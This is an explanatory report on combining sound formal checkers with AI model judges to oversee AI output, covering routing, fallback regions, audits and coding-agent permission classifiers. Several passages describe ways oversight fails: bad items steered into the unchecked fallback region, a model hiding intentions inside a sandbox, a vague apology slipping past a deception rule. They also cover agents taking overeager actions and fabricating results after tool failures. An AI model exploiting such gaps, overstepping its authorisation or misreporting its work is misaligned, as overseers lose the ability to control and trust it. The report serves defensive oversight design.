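# Combining formal checkers and AI judges in oversight: what to send where, and what to do when they disagree

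## Sound checkers, model judges and the ways to combine them

Overseeing an AI system largely means checking what it produces, such as the code it writes, the facts it states and the actions it takes on a computer. People can read only a small share of that output, so programs do much of the checking. Some of these programs are sound checkers, whose positive verdict guarantees a stated property, provided the checker's assumptions hold. For example, a sound checker might prove that a piece of code never reads outside its own memory. Other programs are model judges, which are AI models used to evaluate a piece of work. A model judge can give a verdict on nearly anything, but without a guarantee. Anyone who wants both the guarantee and the breadth has to use the two together, and there is more than one way to do that.

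### Soundness and completeness

Xie, Naik and colleagues, in *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, trace the word "sound" to mathematical logic, where a system of deduction is sound if it proves only valid arguments. Monniaux (2022), in *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation*, defines both soundness and completeness for a procedure that labels formulas true or false. The procedure is sound if it never labels a false formula true, and complete if it labels every true formula true. According to *Towards security defect prediction with AI* (2018), a sound program analysis never accepts an incorrect program, and a complete one always accepts a correct program. Unsoundness therefore leads to false acceptance, where the analysis passes something it should have stopped, and incompleteness leads to false rejection, where it stops something correct.

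A three-line program shows why a tool usually manages only one of these.

```
def pick(n, cells):      # n may be any whole number
    i = (n * n) % 4      # the remainder after dividing by 4
    return cells[i]      # an error if the list has no position i
```

List positions are numbered from 0, and the question is whether the last line can ever fail. A static analyser examines code without running it. A simple one tracks only the range of values each variable can take, and a remainder after division by 4 lies between 0 and 3. If the list has four entries, these are all valid positions, so the analyser has proved that the error cannot occur for any whole number. Running the program could never prove this, because there are infinitely many numbers to try.

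Now suppose the list has one entry. The analyser can no longer rule the error out, so it raises a warning. A test with n = 2 passes, since 4 leaves no remainder. A test with n = 3 crashes, since 9 leaves 1 and the list has no position 1. The crash proves that the error can happen, but the passing test shows only that it doesn't happen when n = 2.

With two entries, the analyser warns again because its range of 0 to 3 runs past position 1. This time the warning is false, because the square of an even number always leaves a remainder of 0 and the square of an odd number always leaves 1, so no input can cause a crash. This behaviour is called over-approximation. *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers* (2018) explains that a sound analysis can prove the absence of errors because it covers every possible execution of the program, but it also covers some impossible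 ones and so warns about errors that never happen.

Tool builders can choose the opposite trade-off. *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector* (2018) describes RacerDX, which detects data races, where two threads of a program access the same memory without coordination. RacerDX reports only the races it can identify with high confidence and leaves others unreported. The meaning of "sound" varies with this choice. According to the abstract of a 2016 talk at the programming conference SPLASH, a sound static analysis catches all bugs, while a sound dynamic analysis, which observes the program as it runs, typically warns only of true bugs. It helps to know which of a "sound" tool's verdicts are guaranteed before relying on it.

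A cleverer analyser that tracked odd and even numbers would clear the two-entry list, but it would fail on some other program. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that no algorithm can decide, for every program, a property of program behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a tool could always tell correctly whether a program can read outside a list. For any program P and any input, we could write a new program that simulates P on that input and then, if the simulation ends, reads outside a list. The new program commits the error exactly when P finishes on that input, so the tool would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. Every real tool therefore raises false warnings, misses bugs, accepts only programs in a restricted form, or sometimes returns "undecided". Rice's theorem doesn't rule out algorithms for many narrower questions, such as whether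 two dates agree or whether a completed Sudoku grid obeys the rules.

For programs, "undecided" is a common result. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports on a yearly competition between fully automatic verification tools, each with 15 minutes of processor time per task. The overall winner for the C language, UAutomizer, solved 16,550 of 36,402 tasks, which puts its coverage (the share of cases with a usable verdict) at about 45%. The runner-up, CPAchecker, solved 59%. The winner raised seven false alarms and produced three wrong proofs, so even tools of this kind make mistakes. The scoring discourages guessing by awarding 2 points for a correct proof and deducting 16 for a false alarm and 32 for a wrong proof. The tasks come from a benchmark collection, so coverage on ordinary code could be higher or lower.

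### Four kinds of checker

Tools that check work automatically differ a good deal in what their verdicts establish. The table runs from the strongest to the weakest.

| Checker | What a pass establishes | What a failure establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The statement follows from the axioms | This proof is faulty; the statement may still be true |
| Sound static analyser | The stated error cannot happen on any input | Perhaps nothing, since the warning may be false |
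| Test | The program behaved as expected on the inputs tried | The program can misbehave, if the test expects the right thing |
| Hand-written matching rule | The text fits the pattern | The text does not fit the pattern |

A proof checker avoids Rice's theorem because a person or an AI system supplies a complete formal proof, and the checker checks each step rather than searching for the proof itself.

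A sound static analyser has to find the argument itself, which limits what it can check. *SATE VI Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria* (Black, 2019) describes how the US standards institute NIST tested such tools. The makers had to claim that their tool was sound, and the tool had to produce findings for at least 75% of the relevant places in the code. It could leave the others undecided, but one incorrect finding disqualified it. Two analysers, Astrée and Frama-C, passed on a collection of small synthetic C programs with planted bugs, and the evaluators also found thousands of errors in the collection's list of those bugs. The collection is an easy test, though. Black notes that many classes of weakness have no formal description, and analysers for large programs mostly give up soundness somewhere. The manifesto *In Defense of Soundiness* calls unsoundness ubiquitous among practical whole-program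 tools that can claim precision and scale.

NIST quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra on tests. He wrote in 1972 that testing can show the presence of bugs but "is hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". Matching rules are even weaker. A rule that compares a model's final answer with a stored one will reject "1/2" where the stored answer is "0.5", and will accept a right answer that the model reached by a lucky guess. The rule is exact about whether the strings match, but a match doesn't prove that the work is correct.

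People who train and evaluate AI models often call both tests and matching rules "verifiers". Neither is sound with respect to correctness, so a pipeline that treats their passes as guarantees can accept incorrect outputs.

### What model judges get wrong

A model judge receives a piece of work and instructions for judging it, such as to decide whether an answer is correct, whether a log shows a breach of the rules, or which of two responses is better. It returns a verdict, often with reasons. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges from nine providers. On JudgeBench, whose 350 items have objectively correct labels, the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with the label 96% of the time. The weakest, Qwen 3 8B, agreed 65% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing between two answers. Performance on one kind of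 question was a poor predictor of performance on another. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, ranked fifth on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, but twentieth on JudgeBench.

Judges also react to things that should make no difference, such as which of two answers comes first. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that MiniMax-M2.7, one of its stronger judges, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order was swapped. Norman and colleagues measured the same model's net lean towards one position and got only 0.02, on a scale where 0.5 would mean always choosing the same position. The two studies used different test sets, but the measures could differ even on the same one, because a judge whose reversals go in both directions can have almost no net lean and still be unreliable on individual cases.

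Asking the same judge again does not expose this sort of fault. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B reproduced their own verdicts almost perfectly but still leaned towards one position by more than 0.10. Researchers in 2023 reported that judges had a large preference for longer answers, but this preference was tiny in all 21 judges.

Adding judges helps less when their errors are correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) uses a standard approximation in which *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ carry as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges. Ten judges, built from five openly available models with two prompt styles each, had an error correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies were each 91–93% accurate on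 400 pairs from the RewardBench test set, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. A majority vote of the three was right 93.3% of the time, barely above their average of 92%.

### Three ways to combine them

The simplest arrangement runs the checker first and sends the remaining cases to the judge. A router, which may be a fixed rule or another model, decides where each case goes. The cases the checker does not cover are called the fallback region. In the example above, the analyser would clear the four-entry list and the judge would look at the other two. The checker's guarantee still holds for everything it clears. If the checker correctly settles 45% of cases and the judge errs on one in ten of the rest, then 5.5% of all verdicts are wrong,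 all of them in the fallback region. The one-in-ten figure may be too low if it comes from a general benchmark, because the cases a checker leaves over are seldom an average sample.

Designers can also divide the work by type of claim. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, built a system for damage reports on medical devices. It checks whether dates, identifiers and numbers exactly match the source, and scores free text by how similar its meaning is to the source, which a model judge could also do. The system caught over 83% of hallucinations in the structured items and 72% of those in free text, so it evidently missed some even where it used exact comparison.

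In another arrangement, the judge decides, using the checker's output as part of the evidence. A capable model might notice that squares leave a remainder of only 0 or 1 and dismiss the analyser's warning about the two-entry list. This helps because false warnings are the main drawback of sound analysis. But the judge could also dismiss the warning about the one-entry list, where the bug is real. The guarantee holds only for cases that the analyser cleared, and only if the judge cannot overturn those results.

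In the last arrangement, a model prepares the question and the checker decides it. *FormalJudge* (2026) applies this to AI agents, systems that carry out a task through a series of actions. Asking a model whether the whole record of actions satisfies every constraint requires a lot of reasoning at once, so FormalJudge breaks the question into "atomic facts", yes-or-no questions that each need only part of the record. Ordinary code reads the facts in structured fields, and a language model answers the rest. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, then handles all the logic for combining the answers. This prevents mistakes in combining the facts, but the facts themselves can still be wrong. If a conclusion needs five facts from the model, and the model gets each right 97% of the time with independent errors, all five will be right only about 86% of the time.

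### Deferring to the tool, and a first doubt

Many designers start from the rule that an exact check should decide wherever one exists. For example, a lookup can check whether a cited document identifier leads to a real document, and asking a language model instead adds a chance of error for no benefit. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives similar advice in its guide to evaluations, which rates grading by code as the fastest and most reliable method. Code also gives the same verdict on the same input each time, and when the verdict is wrong, an engineer can find the line responsible.

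Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, make the fullest argument for using symbolic checks where people can state the constraints exactly, where checking is much easier than solving, and where violations have serious consequences. In their test case, Sudoku, a neural network called SATNet solved 98.3% of puzzles like those it had trained on but 3.2% of puzzles with fewer starting digits. SATNet is a small network from 2019, so this result is weak evidence about how a current frontier model would judge anything. The paper's better point, which doesn't depend on this result, is that accuracy is an average over many cases, while a certificate applies to one case. Knowing that a judge is right 99.9% of the time doesn't tell us which verdict in a thousand is wrong, and adding judges may not reveal it either, because Hossain and colleagues found that judges share errors.

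An example in the same paper shows what can go wrong. In NeurASP, a system that Kong and colleagues present as an example to follow, a neural network reads the digits from images and a logical solver fills in the grid. The solver always satisfies the constraints, "given perceived inputs". If the network misreads a 7 as a 1, the solver may return a grid that satisfies every constraint but solves a different puzzle from the one in the images.

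The four-entry list has the same problem. The analyser correctly proved that `pick` never reads outside the list. But if the programmer wanted a function that could return any of the four entries, `pick` is broken, because dividing a square by 4 never leaves a remainder of 2 or 3, so the function never returns the last two entries. The specification, the formal statement of the property to check, did not include this requirement. This translation gap between the formal question and the one people meant can occur even with a perfect checker. The guarantee also depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for it to hold, including the tool itself.

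## Deciding which cases go to the checker and what happens to the rest

When a pipeline has both a sound checker and a model judge, a router decides which one gets each case. Some routers apply a fixed test, such as whether a command appears on a list. Others try the checker on every case and send the judge those it can't decide. In others, a model reads the case and chooses between the two.

A router can send a judge a question that code could settle, or send code a question that needs judgment. The second mistake, which Rhodes (2026) calls over-claiming in *Not Self-Decidable*, is more dangerous because the case never reaches the judge and nobody learns that it should have. Rhodes gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Whether the disclosure went out in time is arithmetic on two dates, so sending that question to a judge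 only wastes a model call. Whether a conflict is material calls for judgment, and code given that question may pass every disclosure that mentions a conflict at all.

### Fixed tests and undecided results

Fixed tests suit questions that a designer can sort in advance. *VReAct* (2026), a design for AI agents, runs eleven fixed checks on an agent's plan for faults such as a call to a nonexistent tool. It uses a model judge only where these checks cannot decide. *VeryTrace* (2026) handles written reasoning similarly. A program confirms that each step relies only on claims established earlier, and a model audits the content only where needed.

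A fixed test fails when it matches more than its author intended. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users write rules that allow certain commands to run without approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of active command-line users had written such a rule by June 2026, and many of the rules allowed any command that starts Python or a similar interpreter. A Python command can run any program, so a rule that looks narrow can allow almost anything. OpenAI, which makes the coding agent Codex, warns in its documentation that broad rules "often erase the very boundary" between actions that need review and actions that don't.

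If cases are routed by whether the checker returns "undecided", no one has to predict which ones it can handle. But "undecided" can mean several things. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a tool that compares a chatbot's answers with a company policy written as formal rules. Besides "valid" and "invalid", AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* lists five other results. The examples in the table below are from AWS, and the last column gives a sensible response to each result.

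| Result | Example | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiable | The policy requires a year's service and a form, and the answer mentions only the service | Add the missing condition |
| Impossible | Two rules in the policy contradict each other | Correct the policy |
| Translation ambiguous | "Can they take leave?", with no hint of who "they" are | Ask what the question means |
| Too complex | One answer makes hundreds of connected claims | Split the answer up |
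| No translations | Someone asks a benefits policy about the weather | Decline, or send it to the judge |

Only the last of these clearly belongs with a judge. If a judge decides a case where the policy's rules contradict each other, it will still return a verdict, and the contradiction will stay in the policy.

This router misroutes a case when the checker returns a definite verdict that it should have withheld. AWS's tool scores its confidence in each translation from ordinary language into logic and returns "ambiguous" when the score is below a threshold that the user sets. If the threshold is low, more mistranslated questions get a definite verdict. The tool can also translate only part of an answer and report a verdict on that part alongside a "no translations" result. A pipeline that looks only for the word "valid" would then pass the untranslated part unchecked.

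*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) measured how often fixed checks pass wrong work. The system it tested turns business questions into database queries and checks, for example, that each query covers the right period and returns no impossible values. The checks rejected none of 140 queries known to be correct. But 14 of 86 answers that passed in development were wrong, as were 8 of 24 in a separate validation set. A router that sends a judge only the cases the checks leave undecided would never send it these wrong answers.

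### Letting a model choose the tool

Two studies have tested judges that can use tools when a model predicts they would help. Neither used strictly sound checkers, since models wrote the test code or interpreted the search results, but both show how well models choose when to use tools.

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers et al., 2025) describes a system that picks the better of two responses. A language model first answers questions about each response, such as whether running code would help. The system then runs whichever tools seem useful, from a web-based fact checker, a code tool and an arithmetic tool, and a model uses the results to decide. If none do, an ordinary judge decides.

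The tools helped most with competition programming problems. GPT-4o with a detailed prompt called ArenaHard chose the correct program 38% of the time without tools and 72% with them. The 38% is worse than guessing, perhaps because GPT-4 had written all the wrong programs and the judges favoured its style. Some of the gain may therefore come from overcoming this bias. On long factual answers, tools raised GPT-4o's score from 63% to 81% with a simple prompt. With the ArenaHard prompt, it scored 78% without tools and only two points more with them. On hard maths problems, the ArenaHard judge without tools beat every version with them. On simple coding tasks, where the strongest judges were already more than 97% accurate, tools reduced performance by up to 9%.

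Findeis and colleagues also examined how the system routed cases. On tasks that the tools were built for, it almost always used one. On chat and safety tasks, where no tool was likely to help, it reverted to the ordinary judge in 73.9% of cases and ran a tool on the rest. This lowered accuracy by at most about two points. The researchers also inspected 30 failures by hand. In nine, the system had chosen the wrong tool, for instance by checking facts when the right answer was to refuse an unsafe request. In 18, the judge was wrong both with and without tools, so better routing would fix only some of the errors.

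Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, put a price on misrouting. They started with a reward model, which scores responses according to learned human preferences, and added two verifiers. One checks facts. The other writes and runs short programs to check instructions such as a word limit. A model reads each instruction and picks the verifiers, whose results *a*ᵢ the system adds to the reward model's score *r*:

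total = λ*r* + Σ *w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ

Peng and colleagues set λ and all the weights *w*ᵢ to 1. Under this formula, a failed check lowers a response's total but doesn't rule the response out.

With GPT-4o mini running the system, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 72.5%, compared with 56.5% for the reward model alone. When the researchers overrode the router and used the appropriate verifier for each benchmark, accuracy with GPT-4o mini rose by two to four points. With the much weaker Llama 3 8B, the same change raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 52.9% to 73.1%, so poor routing had prevented nearly all the improvement the fact checker could provide there. Giving the fact checker a search engine instead of having it use the model's own knowledge lowered the GPT-4o mini average from 72.5% to 70.3%, possibly because the search results contained irrelevant material.

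Rhodes tested more directly whether models can tell which conditions code can settle. Four models labelled 832 conditions, most of them taken from rules, regulations and test sets, as either checkable by a fixed procedure or in need of judgment. They agreed almost perfectly on clear cases. On text from the EU AI Act and FINRA, a US financial regulator, agreement between pairs of models fell to between 0.20 and 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o erred heavily towards judgment on that text, labelling 74% of the checkable conditions as needing judgment and only 1% of the judgment conditions as checkable. But on the rules of a deployed credit agent, it labelled 71% of the judgment conditions as checkable.

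All four models tended to over-claim on the agent's rules. One rule forbids the agent to set the field `customer_consent_logged` to true without explicit consent. The agent writes this field itself, so a check that reads it would only confirm the agent's own account, even though the name suggests a simple lookup. The sample is small, with 24 judgment questions in the agent's rules, and the four models are old. But a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added later did worse, over-claiming on 92% of those questions.

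Voting doesn't reliably solve this. When all four models called a condition checkable, they were right 97% of the time on the regulations but only 83% on the agent's rules, where their errors coincided. Rhodes therefore proposes having a model write the actual check and using it only if it passes several tests. The check must read fields that the agent cannot write, its verdict must change when those fields are altered, and it must give the same verdict when the record is reworded. On the agent's 73 rules, this procedure admitted 20 conditions, three of them wrongly, while a unanimous vote admitted 41, seven wrongly. The error rates are about the same (15% against 17%), so the main effect was to send more conditions to the judge. The ban on fields that the agent can write still seems worth adopting, since it has little downside and closes an obvious loophole.

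A learned router should also have to beat always running the same verifier, since it may look efficient only because it is compared with running all of them. *RouteAudit* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested routers that chose among three model-based verifiers for school maths problems. In three of four settings, always using one verifier matched the full set with between half and two-thirds fewer calls. At the main price studied, none of the six types of learned router beat the best fixed choice. The test could easily have missed a small gain, and it included no sound checker.

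### What coverage is worth when someone can choose the cases

Suppose a system produces 1,000 bad items and 9,000 good ones. A checker covers 70% of each group and makes no mistakes on the items it covers. The rest go to an AI judge, which passes 20% of the bad items it reviews. The checker stops 700 bad items, the other 300 go to the judge, and 60 get through. The judge alone would have let through 200.

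Now suppose whoever produces the items can control whether the bad ones go to the checker or the judge. An attacker might make every bad answer too long for the checker to process, and training a model against the pipeline could have a similar effect. If all 1,000 bad items go to the judge, it passes 200 of them, the same as with no checker. The number that get through depends only on how many bad items reach the judge and how many of those it misses, not on how many good items the checker can handle.

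The change would barely show in the usual statistics. Overall coverage would fall only from 70% to 63%, because the checker would still settle 6,300 good items. The number of refuted items is more informative, since it would fall from 700 to zero. However, that drop could also mean that the producer has stopped making the errors the checker can catch, and only examining the fallback region can distinguish the two explanations.

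Refusing every undecided case stops all the bad items wherever they fall, but it also rejects 2,700 good ones. All of these figures assume the checker makes no mistakes. If the checker wrongly passed one in ten of the bad items it covers, another 70 would get through in the evenly spread case, for a total of 130.

### When to pay for a stronger check

So far the judge has only said yes or no. Many judges can also give a score, which a pipeline can use to pick out the cases that deserve a more expensive check. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, work out the best way to do this. They assume a weak check, which gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, and a strong check, such as an expert's inspection, whose verdict they treat as the truth. The policy can accept an answer, reject it or call the strong check. Three measures describe how well it does:

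- the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong answers that it accepts without the strong check
- the false rejection rate, which is the share of right answers that it rejects without the strong check
- the share of all answers on which it calls the strong check.

Let each call cost 1, and let λ₁ and λ₂ be the penalties that the designer attaches to the false acceptance and false rejection rates. Write *W* for the weak score, and α₀ and α₁ for the shares of answers that are wrong and right. Suppose also that the scores are calibrated, so that 80% of answers with a score of 0.8 are right, and so on. The lowest achievable cost is then

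V = E[ min{ 1, (λ₁/α₀)(1 − *W*), (λ₂/α₁)*W* } ]

where E is the average over all answers. The terms in the braces are the costs of calling the strong check, accepting and rejecting. An answer with score *W* is wrong with probability 1 − *W*, which is the risk in accepting it, and right with probability *W*, which is the risk in rejecting it. Dividing by α₀ or α₁ is necessary because each penalty applies to a rate among wrong or right answers only. The best policy takes the cheapest option for each answer.

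If both penalties are 2 and half the answers are correct, accepting an answer with score *W* has a loss of 4(1 − *W*), and rejecting it has a loss of 4*W*. Calling the strong check has a loss of 1, so the policy should accept above 0.75, reject below 0.25 and call the strong check in between. For example, accepting has a loss of 0.4 at a score of 0.9, but 1.6 at a score of 0.6, where the policy should call the strong check instead. If both penalties were 1, the two thresholds would meet at 0.5 and calling the strong check would never reduce the loss.

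Calibration alone doesn't make a weak check useful. Its scores also need to be close to 0 or 1, a property Kiyani and colleagues call sharpness. With the same penalties, a check that scores every answer 0.5 is calibrated, but the policy calls the strong check every time, for a penalty of 1 per answer. A check that scores half the answers 0.9 and half 0.1 is also calibrated, and the policy never needs the strong check. The average penalty is then 0.4, with false acceptance and false rejection rates of 10% each.

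In practice the scores may not be calibrated and the mix of questions may change, so the researchers also give an algorithm that adjusts the thresholds as it runs, aiming for error rates the designer sets. The algorithm always calls the strong check when a score falls between the thresholds. It usually accepts or rejects the other answers at once, but it audits a small random share of them with the strong check. Each time the strong check finds a wrong answer, the acceptance threshold moves up if the answer scored above it and down if it didn't. With a target of 5%, the basic upward step is 19 times the downward one, so the threshold tends to settle where about 5% of wrong answers score above it. If the algorithm audits one in ten accepted answers, each wrong answer it finds among them counts ten times, to make up for those it didn't audit.

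Without the random audits, the algorithm would find wrong answers only below the acceptance threshold, and each one it found would lower the threshold. It would accept more and more answers and receive no evidence that anything was wrong.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that the error rates stay near their targets for any sequence of questions, even one that reacts to the algorithm's earlier decisions. However, the margin allowed by the proof shrinks slowly as cases accumulate. With 1,000 wrong answers, audits of one in ten and a step size of 0.05, the upper bound on the false acceptance rate is about 35 percentage points above its target at 95% confidence. With 100,000 wrong answers, it is about 3 points above. Error rates in the experiments were much closer to the target, between 4.3% and 5.4% for a target of 5%.

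Calling the strong check at every step solved 44.2% of small Sudoku puzzles, with 5.32 calls per puzzle. The algorithm solved 43.1% with 2.87 calls, and the weak check alone solved 33.6%. The algorithm saved fewer calls on the hardest maths problems, where the weak scores were less decisive. It reached 60% accuracy with 2 calls per problem, while strong checking at every step reached 63.5% with 2.8. In both experiments the strong check compared the work with a known answer, which an overseer of new work would not have.

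The guarantee doesn't transfer directly to a pipeline with a sound checker. It needs a strong check that can return a verdict on any item, but a sound checker returns "undecided" on exactly the items in the fallback region, so auditing them with the checker would provide no new information. Kiyani and colleagues themselves class specialised tools as weak verification, because such tools typically "certify narrow aspects of an output".

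A pipeline could run the sound checker first and then use the algorithm on the fallback region. The judge would be the weak check and a person the strong one, since a person can at least give a verdict on anything. The guarantee would then be about agreement with that person's verdicts, including the mistaken ones. It would also hold only on average, because the thresholds depend only on the judge's score, not the content. With a 5% false acceptance rate, the false acceptances could all be one type of error that the judge always scores highly.

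### Fixed rules and model reviewers in coding agents

Claude Code's auto mode first applies any fixed permission rules that block an action or require a person's approval. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reads, searches and edits inside the project then go ahead without review, while a model classifier decides whether to allow the rest, including shell commands and web requests. Auto mode also suspends the broad interpreter rules described earlier, which would let commands skip the classifier.

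The classifier has a fast stage that flags anything suspicious and a slower stage that reconsiders only the flagged cases. Anthropic's published error rates show the trade-off between the two stages.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
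| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one that goes beyond what the user authorised, such as deleting remote branches after a vague request to clean up. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic reported that, in later tests against synthetic attacks, changes to the classifier reduced its miss rate from 12% to 7%.

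OpenAI's Codex has a similar design. Most actions stay in a sandbox that restricts which files and network connections the agent can use, and a separate model reviews requests to go beyond it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 internal actions, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer denied seven of the other 720 and approved the rest. In tests on synthetic cases, it stopped 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of attacks that hid instructions in material the agent was reading. These rates cover only the actions that reach the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues point out that a model hiding its intentions could act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer would not see it.

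### Choosing what to do with undecided cases

A pipeline can refuse undecided cases, send them to a person, let the judge decide, add random audits, or change the task so that fewer cases are undecided. The table applies these choices to the 10,000 items from the earlier calculation. For simplicity, it assumes that the judge passes every good item and that an auditor catches every bad item in the sample.

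| Choice | Bad items passed, spread evenly | Bad items passed, all in the fallback region | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 2,700 good items lost |
| Ask a person | Depends on the person | Depends on the person | 3,000 to 3,700 reviews |
| Let the judge decide | 60 | 200 | 3,000 to 3,700 model calls |
| Judge, plus an audit of 10% of what it passes | 54 | 180 | The model calls and about 280 reviews |
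| Raise coverage to 85%, judge the rest | 30 | 200 | Engineering work and fewer model calls |

Refusal makes sense where a false acceptance would be very harmful and a good item can wait or be resubmitted. Some tools for sorting static-analysis warnings similarly keep every warning they cannot resolve. Refusal is less attractive when people can switch the system off, as users of coding agents often do when interrupted too much.

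Asking a person is the most expensive option per case and may catch few bad items. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with Claude Code and replaced one approval request per session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Testers who had already seen 50 or more requests stopped about 5%. At the 13.6% rate, people would let through 259 of the 300 bad items in the evenly spread case. Careful reviewers might do far better, because the testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk and Anthropic was evaluating its own product. In real sessions, users reject 3% of requests to run a command but 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, which suggests that people review a few substantial questions more carefully than many small ones.

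An audit removes few bad items directly, but it can reveal a shift that the other statistics don't show. If the bad items are spread evenly, auditing 10% of what the judge passes would find about six of them. If they had all moved into the fallback region, the same audit would find about 20. The sample has to be random because the judge already stops most of the cases it finds suspicious.

Changing the task often takes less work than reviewing the same harmless cases indefinitely. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation advises users who see too many routine requests to fix the boundary first, for example by giving the agent a scratch folder or allowing one precise command such as `cargo test`. In Rhodes's credit example, the lender could have its web form record the customer's consent in a field that the agent cannot write, which would turn part of a judgment about a conversation into a lookup.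 Higher coverage alone doesn't help against someone who can put every bad item among the cases that remain undecided, as the last row of the table shows. But at 85% coverage, refusing all undecided cases would still stop every bad item, and the number of good items lost would fall from 2,700 to 1,350.

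## Translating a question into a form the checker can settle

A sound checker can settle only formal statements, but people write instructions and policies in ordinary language. In most pipelines that check AI systems, a language model translates them into formal statements. If the model misreads an instruction, the formal statement won't match it, and the checker cannot detect this translation gap. The pipeline is therefore still exposed to the unreliability of model judges, but at the translation step.

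### From an instruction to a verdict

*FormalJudge* illustrates its method with a user who asks an agent to book a trip to Paris on an $800 budget. If the agent books a flight, the hotel stay must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a three-night hotel stay for $300 that starts on 15 March. Code or a model must read facts such as the total cost, arrival date and check-in date from the record. A model then writes the conditions in Dafny, here "total ≤ budget" and "if there is a flight, check-in ≥ arrival". Dafny passes them to Z3, a solver that works out whether logical formulas can be true.

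The total is $750, so the budget condition holds. The date condition fails because 15 March comes before 16 March, so the verdict is "unsafe".

That verdict is right, but the date condition doesn't match the instruction. The user wanted the stay to start on the arrival day, but the formula also allows any later day. A hotel booked from 18 March would pass and leave the traveller without a room for two nights. Z3 could not catch this, because nothing is wrong with the formula as logic. The example is an illustration in a published paper, not system output, which suggests that people easily miss this sort of slip.

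Meaning can be lost at every step:

| Step | What could go wrong in this example |
|---|---|
| Choosing the facts and conditions | The user may also expect a flight home, which no condition mentions |
| Reading the facts | If $300 is the price per night, the trip costs $1,350 |
| Writing the formula | "On the arrival day" becomes "on or after the arrival day" |
| Interpreting the verdict | Someone takes "safe" to mean that the trip is what the user wanted |

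### Whether a solver makes a judge immune to persuasion

The researchers tested the system on records from seven agent models and three benchmarks. Agent-SafetyBench covers harmful actions, VitaBench covers users' constraints on things like food orders and travel, and Deceivers covers agents that invent results after a tool fails. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge model, the system beat a plain judge by an average of about 16 percentage points on Agent-SafetyBench, 9 on VitaBench and 28 on Deceivers. On Deceivers, even a 7-billion-parameter model detected deception by a 72-billion-parameter agent more than 90% of the time.

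Much of this "accuracy" is agreement with other models. *FormalJudge* says the correct labels come from a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and its appendix names only Claude Opus 4.5 as the source of the VitaBench labels. The model under test therefore helped set the labels.

Deceivers is better in this respect, because the researchers broke the tools on purpose and knew which runs they had tampered with. They expected deception when an agent with broken tools gave a substantive answer without disclosing the problem. However, one of the system's rules for detecting deception looks for almost the same thing, a tool error followed by a substantive answer with no disclosure. The plain judge was told only to decide whether the agent was honest or deceptive. Some of the 28-point gain may come from this rule and the 15 well-chosen questions behind the system's rules.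 Ordinary code could combine the answers as well as a theorem prover, since this takes only a few "ands", "ors" and "nots".

The paper also claims "immunity to persuasive manipulation", because the verifier uses only facts from actions and observations and ignores the agent's explanations. Persuasion can't lead Z3 to a false conclusion, but a model still answers the factual questions, and several of them require it to read what the agent wrote.

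In one of the paper's examples, an agent fails to open a PDF but writes a confident memo about its contents anyway. The system correctly calls this deceptive. If the agent had added a vague apology, the rule above would no longer apply, because the prompt for the disclosure question counts "any apology or admission of task failure" as disclosure. Another rule covers agents that fabricate after a disclosure, but it depends on a model recognising the fabrication. The plain judge failed to do so in the original case and called the agent honest.

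Because each question is narrow and many need only part of the record, the design reduces the opportunities for persuasion, but it doesn't remove them. In the VitaBench tests, the system also included a language model as an "aggregator", so the solver may not have made the final decision. The paper attributes most of the remaining errors to breaking down the instruction and extracting the facts.

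### Translating the rules once

Another option is to translate a policy once, have people correct the translation, and reuse it for every case. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) does this for customer-service AI agents. Before each tool call runs, the system checks it against a policy written in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs. A model drafted the rules from written retail, airline and telecom policies, and people reviewed and corrected the drafts. The final version has 45 rules in 583 lines.

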